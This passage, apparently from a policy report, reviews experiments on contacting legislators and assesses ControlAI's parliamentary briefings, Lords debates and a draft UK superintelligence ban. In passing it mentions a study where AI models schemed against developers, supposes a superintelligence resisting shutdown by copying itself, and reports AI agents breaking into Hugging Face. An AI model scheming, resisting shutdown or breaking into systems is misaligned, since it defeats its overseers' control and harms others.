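Some trials have also tested slower kinds of organising. 50CAN describes a trial in 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, in which organisers spent two and a half years trying to reduce the sale of alcohol to young people. They held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents. Local police, alcohol sellers and event organisers changed their practices. A later trial in the Cherokee Nation, in Oklahoma, cut the success rate of young-looking people trying to buy alcohol by 18 percentage points. Both trials combined meetings, press coverage and pressure on local institutions, so they can't show how much of the change came from contact with officials.

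### Telling legislators what their district thinks

Letters and calls are a poor guide to what a whole district wants. An alternative is to poll the district and send the legislator the results. Butler and Nickerson tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). Before a special session of New Mexico's legislature in the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with opinion in their district.

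Phone calls in favour of a bill, like those in Bergan's experiment, push every legislator towards yes, while a poll pushes some towards yes and others towards no, depending on opinion in the district. The average effect on support could therefore be close to zero even if the polls changed many votes, so Butler and Nickerson measured agreement with the district instead. An AI campaign that copied them would have to accept that some of its polls might lose it votes.

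Their result suggests that legislators want to follow public opinion but often don't know what it is. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021). In two field experiments, they invited 2,346 state legislators to view an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it. Those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

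Low take-up alone made a large average effect almost impossible. Even if the dashboard had changed the behaviour of those who opened it by 20 percentage points, the intention-to-treat effect would have been about 2 percentage points.

The two studies can both be right. Butler and Nickerson sent each legislator local numbers on spending proposals that were about to come to a vote, while Kalla and Porter's legislators had to visit a website, with no particular decision pending. Butler and Nickerson also measured votes, whereas Kalla and Porter measured perceptions of public opinion. The lesson for campaigners is to send a short poll result on a specific bill shortly before the vote. National polls on AI posted on a website, however lopsided, probably reach few of the legislators they are meant for.

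### Lobbyists with facts

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments from 2016 to 2018 that tested a version of a common assumption among advocates, that officials would act if they understood the issue. In the experiments, three lobbyists who already had good relationships in their legislatures gave legislators technical information about bills they cared about.

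The lobbyist in the first experiment was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern in a southern state, who resembles the volunteers PauseAI trains. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed each one face to face on four bills, chosen at random from 16 that would help veterans. For comparison, a staffer from the legislature's own Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to other legislators and met 25 of 29. Camp and colleagues then recorded which legislators cosponsored which bills.

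The other three experiments took place in a northern state. In 2016 and again in 2017, a private college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the state budget. Each legislator also got a one-page research report on one of the two items, chosen at random. In 2018, the president of a universities' trade association emailed roughly half of 196 legislators about student aid and asked them to tweet in support of it.

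None of this had a detectable effect. The estimated effect of the veteran's briefings on cosponsorship was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, and the true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The estimated effect of the college's reports on the rate of supportive tweets was −1.4 points in 2016 (standard error 1.4) and −0.9 points in 2017 (standard error 1.7). In 2018 no legislator in either group tweeted at all. These results are compatible with a small benefit from lobbying, but they rule out effects close to Bergan's 12 or 20 points on these measures.

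The staffer may have done better, but the estimate is imprecise. Legislators assigned to him cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he covered, against 16.3% in the control group. Part of this gap arose because two popular bills had ended up in his share by chance. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated an effect of 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 10 points. They nevertheless write that legislators found the same facts persuasive when they came from the staffer. An experiment with him a year earlier raised cosponsorship by about 5 points, which makes this claim more believable, but the four-point estimate can't establish it by itself.

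The four experiments do not prove that lobbying fails. In 2016 and 2017, every legislator got the request to tweet, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the research report, not the effect of the request. A tweet is also an odd outcome to measure, although the college's lobbyist said he would count one as a big win. In 2018, dozens of colleges visited legislators about student aid on an "Advocacy Day", so the control group was lobbied too.

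Camp and colleagues also summarise two related experiments. In a 2020 study by Alan Yan, a phone call from an interest group's own staff didn't make state legislators more likely to support its legislation, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Christian Grose and colleagues found in 2022 that lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support for an education budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, but had no such effect when it took place in the capitol building.

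The pattern fits the idea that legislators care who is talking to them. A constituent can vote against them, a caucus staffer works for them, and a lobbyist has an obvious interest in the result. The comparison is rough, though, because the experiments involved different bills and states, and the researchers measured different things.

Camp and colleagues offer a further explanation. Party leaders, lobbyists, reporters and constituents all press legislators at once, and these pressures can't all have large, consistent and independent effects. If every campaign that sent three emails could move votes by 20 points, legislators who hear from dozens of campaigns in a session would change their positions constantly. Legislators must therefore ignore most appeals, and the two campaigns Bergan worked with may have been exceptions.

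### Constituents who disagree

A campaign needs to win over legislators who don't already agree with it, but they may be the least inclined to respect its messages. The political scientists Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes showed state and local officials an imaginary letter from a constituent that either supported or opposed a controversial policy. According to Bergan, officials rated the writer as less knowledgeable when the letter disagreed with them. He thinks this habit could explain why politicians tend to believe the public is closer to their own views than polls suggest.

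Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan then looked for a way around the problem. They asked local officials across the United States to judge an imaginary email for or against raising the minimum wage. In one version the writer claimed to have "read a lot about" the subject, and in another the writer summarised and cited a study. Officials who disagreed with the writer gave lower marks on every question, including whether the writer was sincere, represented the community and had written the email personally. Citing a study made officials more likely to think the writer understood the issue, and it did so more than claiming to have read about it. Officials did not then give the writer lower marks on other questions to compensate.

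Someone writing to a sceptical legislator about AI could therefore describe a specific test result from the AI Security Institute instead of saying that experts are worried. The benefit is probably modest, because officials rated these letters in a survey, and a legislator may think a constituent is well informed and still vote the other way.

This tendency to discount disagreement also helps explain how a poll might persuade a legislator when a letter doesn't. A legislator can dismiss one person as uninformed more easily than several hundred randomly chosen constituents.

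### What 12 percentage points could be worth

Suppose a campaign randomly picks 50 state legislators and gets constituents to call them about a bill. If the Michigan estimate applies, each legislator becomes 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes, so the campaign should expect 50 × 0.12 = 6 extra votes. The real number could be higher or lower by chance, and the campaign won't know which votes the calls changed.

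The estimate itself is also uncertain. *Writing Your Representatives* describes both of Bergan's results as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. By the usual standard, each result's 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) therefore excludes zero. Because such intervals normally extend equally far on either side of the estimate, the interval around 12 points can be no wider than roughly 0 to 24, and the interval around 20 no wider than roughly 0 to 40.

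The table applies these ranges to 50 legislators. For comparison, it also shows the two kinds of briefing that Camp and colleagues tested in the southern state, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors. The briefing rows count cosponsors of a bill instead of votes.

| Treatment | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Expected extra supporters among 50 legislators | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
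| Constituents' emails, New Hampshire | 20 | 10 | 0 to 20 at the widest |
| Constituents' calls, Michigan | 12 | 6 | 0 to 12 at the widest |
| Caucus staffer's briefing | 4.0 | 2 | −1 to 5 |
| Citizen advocate's briefing | −1.2 | −0.6 | −2.7 to 1.5 |
| A campaign with no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true effect of constituent calls is probably below 12 points. If calls really added 5 points, a trial with 148 legislators would usually miss the effect, and would reach statistical significance mainly when the estimate happened to land well above 5. Since journals prefer significant results, published small trials tend to overstate effects.

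The number of legislators left to persuade also matters. If 40 of the 50 would have voted yes anyway, gaining six votes means persuading six of the other ten, which is a lot to expect from a few phone calls. If 46 would have voted yes anyway, gaining six is impossible because only four are left.

Extra votes change whether a bill passes only when the result is close. Michigan's lower house has 110 members, so a bill needs 56 votes to pass. If a bill has 51 supporters, six more would be enough to pass it, but three would not. With 40 or 70, six more would not change the outcome, though a bigger majority might still help the bill in the other chamber.

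*Writing Your Representatives* uses Bergan's two experiments to build a rough model of Congress. It assumes smaller effects than the 12 and 20 points in those experiments, uses congressional records to estimate how often a small shift in votes would have changed a result, and scales up for population. It then doubles the number of messages needed because Congress gets more attention than state legislatures. The median estimate is that changing the outcome of one vote would take 2.2 million messages, with a 90% range of 810,000 to 17 million. The median cost is $58 million, including the value of volunteers' time. The post argues that a federal AI law like California's transparency act would be worth that cost, though it calls the evidence weak.

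On that model, 19,000 messages have about a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress. The 195,000 messages that ControlAI says it has helped people send would have had about a 10% chance if all of them had gone to Congress about a single bill. But the calculation gives every message equal weight, which fits poorly with the Michigan finding that 65 calls were no more effective than 22. If the first few messages to each office have most of the effect, a campaign would do better to count the offices that have heard from at least a few constituents, and look for those that have heard from none, than to count messages.

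### Applying the results to AI bills

A member of Congress is much harder to influence than a state representative in New Hampshire. Members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, according to figures quoted in *Writing Your Representatives*, and the number has probably grown. Three emails would go unnoticed among that many. *Talking to Congress* notes a shortage of high-quality studies of constituent contact at the federal level.

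In the non-experimental study *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld tracked the positions that members of Congress took on the North American Free Trade Agreement before the November 1993 vote. They found no evidence that members changed position as opinion in their constituencies shifted, and suggest that interest groups may have mattered more. The study concerns opinion rather than phone calls, and members may respond to people who contact them even if they don't follow the polls.

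The evidence applies more readily to state legislatures, which have passed most US AI safety laws. But these legislatures vary enormously. A California state senator represents nearly a million people, more than a US House member does, so the New Hampshire estimate is probably a poor guide to California's legislature, where much of the fighting over AI has taken place.

AI bills also differ in how much attention they attract. The Michigan bill in Bergan and Cole's experiment got little press coverage, and the parties had no fixed positions on it, although some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights. Bergan expects constituent contact to matter less on more prominent and polarised issues. A technical bill on how companies report AI accidents might resemble the Michigan bill, but a ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders champions and Donald Trump opposes does not, at least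 for members who follow either man's lead.

More messages won't necessarily make up for this. Cluverius's *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, found that the volume of messages had no effect on how legislators responded on prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. Cluverius's explanation is that email is so easy to send that volume has become uninformative, so legislators rely on whether they trust the source. If this is right, a large volume of emails could hurt the kind of obscure AI bill that a few calls should help most. This evidence deserves less weight than Bergan's on that point, because it comes from survey answers while Bergan looked at votes. It is still a reason to prefer a few real calls to a large number of one-click emails.

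The Michigan bullying bill also differs from AI safety bills in the opposition it faced. There was little other campaigning on it, although at least one conservative Christian group opposed it. AI safety bills face trade associations and super PACs that can pay for calls of their own. If both sides phone the same office, the calls might cancel out, or the legislator might conclude that they are manufactured and ignore them all. Still, a side that doesn't call could lose votes to one that does. None of the experiments above randomised two opposing campaigns, so they can't show which of these happens.

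The experiments also mostly study the wrong stage for many AI bills. Bergan measured votes, but the Sanders–Casar bill never got out of committee. Its supporters needed a committee chair to take it up before any floor vote could matter. Camp and colleagues likewise studied bills that lawmakers had already drafted, and suggest that lobbying may have more influence earlier, when members decide what goes on the agenda and what a bill says. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that many studies examine lobbying's effect on individual legislators, but few show any relationship with a bill's final outcome.

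It would be hard to test by experiment whether contact changes the legislative agenda, because few people control it. Camp and colleagues had to exclude party leaders from two of their trials because the college's lobbyist needed to contact them regardless of random assignment. In a third, they excluded legislative leaders and holders of key committee posts. The average effect on ordinary members may be a poor guide to how contact affects the people who decide whether an AI bill gets a hearing.

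Researchers can at least measure steps short of a vote, such as agreeing to a meeting. For *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, Wiener sent state legislators meeting requests on behalf of a women's issue group. Female legislators were twice as likely as male legislators to respond to a simple request. Signalling that the group had mobilised constituents affected men and women differently, so the best approach may depend on who receives the request. A meeting lets an advocate make a case but doesn't guarantee the legislator's vote.

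The usual arguments about AI risk may not be the best way to persuade constituents to contact officials. 50CAN describes experiments in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. A paragraph on how it threatened recipients' health made them more concerned but cut petition signatures by 13% compared with a standard message, and a paragraph on threats to their food cut signatures by 15%. In a later experiment, describing the health benefits of clean energy increased signatures. Warnings of extinction might also reduce signatures, or might be so much more alarming that they work differently. Campaigns could test this cheaply by sending two versions of an email to random halves of their lists.

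Groups campaigning on AI risk could test whether messages from their supporters change legislators' votes. Bergan has urged citizen groups to run more experiments, and an AI campaign's online forms already match each supporter with the legislator to contact. The campaign could pick legislators at random, ask only their constituents to write before a vote, and compare how those legislators and the others voted.

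The main obstacle is sample size. Even a trial that used all 535 members of Congress, half of them as a control group, could reliably detect only effects of about 12 percentage points or more on a closely divided vote, unless researchers used party and past votes to make the estimate more precise. Detecting a 5-point effect the same way would take more than 3,000 legislators. No American legislature is that large, but there are more than 7,000 state legislators, and several states often consider similar AI bills in the same year. Campaigns in those states could agree on a common design and pool their results. They would have to avoid contacting some legislators before a vote on a bill they cared about, which would be hard for people who believe that AI could kill everyone.

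## Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI's British campaign depends mainly on meetings. Its advisers request 45 minutes with a politician, explain why people might lose control of superintelligence, and ask the politician to sign a public statement. The experiments by Camp and colleagues give some reason to doubt this method, since lobbyists who briefed American legislators won no measurable support. ControlAI nevertheless reports that almost half of the politicians it briefs sign the statement.

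### From a cold email to a meeting

The campaign started in December 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author cover the campaign's first sixteen months. Both are from Torchbearer Community, which trains people in ControlAI's methods. They describe a funnel that runs from outreach to briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action.

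In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes the early stages of its briefings. She briefed over 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd or the Northern Ireland Assembly.

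She began by looking for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and she soon ran out of names. Writing to everyone else worked better than she expected. When people didn't answer, she kept writing, because she thought a reply depended on her message being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She reports that nobody got angry. At the end of each meeting, she tries to ask which colleagues might be interested.

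Lawmakers had a practical reason to accept, since hardly anyone around them can research AI. An MP's few staff spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff at all. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks. Several told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. ControlAI offered to be a source of information before most offices had looked for one.

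### Inside a briefing

García Martínez opens by showing a lawmaker the one-sentence extinction statement from 2023, and explains who Hinton and Bengio are while the lawmaker reads the list of signatories. Some remark on finding Bill Gates there. She then tells them that the list surprised her too, and moves on to why these people are worried. She doesn't open by saying herself that AI could wipe out humanity, because the lawmaker would ask how, and she thinks an adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to answer convincingly so early in the conversation.

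She starts with the phrase "AI is grown, not built", explaining that AI learns from data and that inspecting it reveals little about how it works. She quotes a podcast remark by Dario Amodei that people "maybe" understand 3% of it. She adds that companies are giving these systems more freedom to act on their own, and cites a 2024 study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In that study, some models schemed against their developers' intentions.

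The case for regulation is that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety, just as engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load and drug companies must run trials before they sell a drug. The analogy is easy to follow, but engineers know what load a bridge has to carry, while a general AI system has countless uses and no agreed test of safety. ControlAI concludes that nobody should build the most powerful systems, whereas the British government has concluded that regulators should deal with each use separately.

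García Martínez also brings polls and recent newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep. She wants lawmakers to leave with arguments short enough to repeat, because a politician who signs something will have to defend it to colleagues and constituents. She keeps about 80% of the pitch fixed and uses the rest to try new examples. She prefers to try them on staff first, since staff ask more questions and are more open about what they didn't understand.

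Some lawmakers object that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to issue warnings. These examples address the charge of self-interest, but sincere experts can still be wrong, and other experts with no financial stake disagree with them. A lawmaker who hears only this briefing would not learn how wide the disagreement is.

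Other objections come from everyday experience, such as one staffer's remark that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez finds that concrete examples of alarming AI behaviour help a little. Some lawmakers think regulation is hopeless because governments couldn't even control social media, and she answers that this is a reason to act before a technology is released. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. She also finds it useful to explain early on that a system can scheme without being conscious or evil.

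### What the conversion rate leaves out

One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met had signed by mid-May 2025. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, one of them with the Prime Minister's office, and reported a conversion rate of about 48.5%.

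That rate covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began, so it excludes those who signed by email, or in person before the briefing started. Even if the rate applied to all 160 meetings, it would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. More than a third therefore seem to have come from people who signed because they were asked and needed no briefing.

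The rate also excludes lawmakers who ignored or declined the invitation. Lawmakers who spend 45 minutes hearing about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues, so ControlAI should not expect half of the remaining MPs to sign.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two looks like progress. If both figures counted the same thing, about 60% of the people ControlAI met in the second period must have signed. The pitch may have improved with practice, or the news may have made lawmakers more worried about AI. Some politicians briefed in early 2025 may also have signed months later, in which case the first figure is too low and the improvement is smaller than it looks.

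ControlAI also helps people email their representatives. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two briefings.

The gap is much smaller when measured per month of work. Suppose each email took its sender five minutes. Ten thousand emails would then take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, and would have produced one or two signatures a month. About three advisers worked for sixteen months, a total of 48 months of work, and gained the other 115 to 120 signatures, or about two and a half a month. The advisers also spent some of that time on debates and legislation, so the real difference could be larger. The two kinds of time aren't interchangeable, however, because a supporter with five spare minutes usually can't brief a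 member of the House of Lords.

None of this shows what caused the signatures. An MP who signed after receiving emails may also have had a briefing, and emails may have persuaded other MPs to accept a briefing. There is no control group, and most of the emails date from the second half of 2025 or later, when the campaign already had momentum.

Because ControlAI cannot contact everyone at once, it could easily create a comparison group by inviting the remaining parliamentarians in batches, in random order. Researchers could then compare how often the early and late batches signed, asked questions about superintelligence or backed amendments. Unlike in the trials of constituent contact, the campaign could still invite everyone.

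### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza compares ControlAI's recruitment with eight other British campaigns and concludes that its speed is at or near the top. The authors declare a conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. Much of the data on ControlAI also comes from its own impact report and its staff.

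The table covers the four of the eight campaigns that recruited members of Parliament to a specific position, and it counts only MPs. Of the other four, Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors. The Conservative Environment Network and Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, count members of parliamentary groups, which is a looser commitment. The monthly rates are calculated from the totals in the post.

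| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| ControlAI (2024) | A statement on superintelligence | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 36 | 1.4 |

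ControlAI is in the middle on this measure. It does better in the original comparison because that also counts peers and devolved politicians, who make up almost two-thirds of its signatories. Averages also make a young campaign look better, since the most willing politicians tend to sign first. Zero Hour has kept up the same average for more than five years.

The case for ControlAI is stronger when we compare starting positions. In 2011, the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, 61% public support for a referendum and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. Friends of the Earth got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and a subject that most politicians had never considered. According to lgonza, at its launch the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator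 anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

The post's estimate that ControlAI's 125 signatories make up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians appears to be too high. Westminster has roughly 1,400 to 1,500 members and the devolved legislatures have nearly 300 more, so 125 is closer to 7%. The estimate seems to include devolved politicians among the signatories but not in the total number of parliamentarians.

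lgonza also recommends more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. The comparison can't support this, because it measures how fast politicians sign and not how much their signatures reduce the risk. The campaigns that did change the law also had far more public pressure behind them.

ControlAI spent its time with backbenchers and peers, while AI companies mostly talked to ministers, who control most of what Parliament passes. British transparency records list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI policy, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. Many of the industry's meetings probably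 had nothing to do with superintelligence, and ministers have good reasons to meet companies.

### The House of Lords debates

On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban.

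Several speeches echoed ControlAI's briefings. Baroness Ritchie credited its advisers for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Baroness Foster described AI systems as "grown", and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's remark about 3%. Both ideas are common in writing on AI risk, so peers could have met them elsewhere, but García Martínez seems right to favour arguments that people can repeat. Repetition can remove the uncertainty from a claim, though. In a second debate three weeks later, Lord Clement-Jones dropped Amodei's "maybe" and told peers that Amodei "admits that we understand only 3%" of how current systems work.

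The second debate was on a narrower question from the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who wanted an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, about half favoured a moratorium or prohibition, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable and preferred a consultation on forcing companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, which tests them only by voluntary agreement.

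Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued most bluntly against a moratorium. He said that North Korea got the bomb even though a nuclear weapons programme needs enormous facilities that other countries can see. Superintelligence would be much easier to hide, he argued, so a moratorium that bound only the West would leave North Korea or al-Qaeda free to build it. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so the objection about binding only the West doesn't quite apply to his proposal, but hidden development would still be a problem because a treaty works only if compliance can be checked. In the earlier debate, Goldsmith had noted that advanced AI depends on scarce chips and very large data centres, which governments could monitor. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long building the most powerful systems will require equipment that is hard to hide.

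Baroness Harding's proposal, which came from outside the campaign, was to copy the inquiry into embryo research that Mary Warnock led from 1982 to 1984. The inquiry recommended a 14-day limit on experiments at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. Hunt praised the model and Tarassenko backed a similar commission for AI, although they disagreed about a moratorium.

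Debates of this kind end without a vote, and the ministers conceded little. Lord Leong and Baroness Lloyd both said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, an approach that Clement-Jones had already argued makes no sense for a system more intelligent than its regulator. Both ministers also pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. Lloyd would not speculate about legislation and did not directly address the proposed moratorium.

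The government's position hardly changed over the following months. In December 2025, before either debate, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan had written that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 a minister answered a question about existential risk by citing rules at the point of use, according to proceedings recorded by Westminster Brief. In July the government told the Lords it was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Burnham's more urgent language came later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and AI company staff had issued their own warnings, so it is hard to credit the briefings with the change.

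### A kill switch and a ban

The campaign also produced draft laws. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. New clause 12 (NC12) would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The emergency would have to carry a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on possible causes, including the development of superintelligence.

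ControlAI helped draft the amendment. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, according to lgonza, who says this was the first time Parliament had "considered" statutory powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. That is an overstatement, because any group of MPs can propose an amendment, and the post also notes that the House had not yet considered this one by 5 May.

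According to ControlAI, Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that Britain was unprepared. But a shutdown power is least useful against the system he fears, because ControlAI's supporters expect a superintelligence to copy itself and resist being switched off, and a British minister could not order a data centre in Texas to close. The power would be more useful against a less capable system that malfunctioned or was attacking a power grid. This may be why it attracted co-sponsors more readily than a ban would have.

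On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the ban. ControlAI wrote the text with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft defines superintelligence by the danger it poses, as any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, punishable by up to life in prison. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft would also restrict work that brings superintelligence closer. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI system's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies on its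 own. Suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, and inspectors could enter business premises and test systems there.

The draft's most immediate effect would be on automated AI research. An engineer who deliberately worked on getting AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research without close human approval would commit an offence, even if no superintelligence resulted. This offence, too, would be punishable by up to life in prison. The draft would criminalise work that many researchers consider ordinary progress, though supporters can reasonably answer that a ban is useless if it applies only after someone has built what it prohibits.

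Work done wholly outside Britain would not be an offence, so most of the largest American and Chinese developers could continue at home. The clause that matters for them would require ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition, with at least two ministerial meetings a year. Before he introduced the bill, Sobel wrote in an article for PoliticsHome that superintelligence was an international security problem that needed an international solution.

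The government refused its support the same day. It said that a ban wasn't the "right approach" but that it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Such bills very rarely become law because they get little debating time and usually lack government support, according to Pinsent Masons. MPs often introduce them to raise awareness of an issue (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*). The AI rules now under discussion in Britain, including Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact and the bill a committee of MPs wants, would regulate the technology without banning superintelligence.

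### Are signatures cheap?

Critics can fairly say that signing the statement commits a lawmaker to very little. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads are on record calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. They also agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its manifesto for the 2024 election, so a Labour MP who signs is endorsing what the party has already promised.

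The statement does not mention a ban, but Clement-Jones told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign and that its proposals included banning superintelligence. A listener could easily have concluded that all of them wanted a ban. Sobel's bill, with its life sentences, goes much further than the statement, and some signatories would surely not support it. Even the much milder NC12 had only 11 co-sponsors, although about 46 MPs had signed the statement.

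García Martínez makes the good point in reply that parliamentarians are polite, so praise after a meeting is worth little, and a public signature is better evidence that they took the briefing seriously. People also told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would sign a statement with such strong wording. She presents the signature as support for the concern that AI could cause extinction, which is a stronger reading than the text requires. Still, a politician who signs takes some risk of looking foolish.

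Signatures also help ControlAI find the few people willing to do more. NC12's co-sponsors included two signatories from opposite ends of British politics, Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. Most of the campaign's visible results depended on a handful of politicians, notably Fairfax, Hunt and Sobel. If the 125 signatures are mainly a way to find such people, the number of sponsors measures success better than the number of signatures.

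Elections can also shrink a list of supporters. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's cross-party list is less exposed to one party's defeat, and about half of its Westminster signatories are peers, who don't stand for election. Peers also have no constituents, so letters and calls from voters can't influence them in the usual way, which gives briefings an advantage for advocates seeking support in the Lords.

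### Canada and the United States

lgonza reports that one ControlAI employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. That is around eleven lawmakers a month, compared with just over three meetings a month for each adviser on the British team. Canadian politicians may have been easier to reach, or the method may have improved before ControlAI used it there. lgonza also reports that several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. These are a more substantial result than meetings alone, though it isn't clear how much the briefings contributed to them.

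Access is harder in Washington. Over a similar period, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff", which could suggest far more contact with members. Meeting staff is still worthwhile because they write the memos that members read.

ControlAI also asks for more in the United States than in Britain. Its American advisers ask for a global prohibition on superintelligence, while the British statement calls for binding regulation. A signature in London and a sympathetic meeting in Washington would therefore be evidence of quite different things.

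### When a volunteer takes the meeting

A volunteer who asks their own representative for a meeting has an advantage over ControlAI's staff because the volunteer can vote for or against that representative. In Britain, MPs hold regular surgeries, where constituents can raise problems in person. In the Congressional Management Foundation's surveys, congressional staff rated constituents' visits above every other form of contact.

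García Martínez advises people to read the lawmaker's past remarks on AI beforehand, which in Britain means searching Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Volunteers should explain terms such as "frontier systems" in plain words or avoid them. She recommends speaking slowly and asking about the lawmaker's own concerns instead of delivering a speech. She also suggests noticing when the lawmaker writes something down, since that often means the point made an impression. Volunteers should take their own notes discreetly. She once took notes so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy, perhaps after saying something not meant to be shared.

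PauseAI wants its volunteers to call the situation an emergency. García Martínez also thinks advocates shouldn't hide a belief that humanity could go extinct, but she would have them cite Hinton and Bengio first. Her approach is probably better for a volunteer with no technical background, who can show a lawmaker the list of names but would struggle to defend a forecast.

If a volunteer ends the meeting with a clear request, others can check the result. The volunteer could ask the lawmaker to sign a statement, send a minister a written question or introduce them to a colleague. Without a request, the volunteer may leave with a pleasant impression but no idea whether anything will happen.

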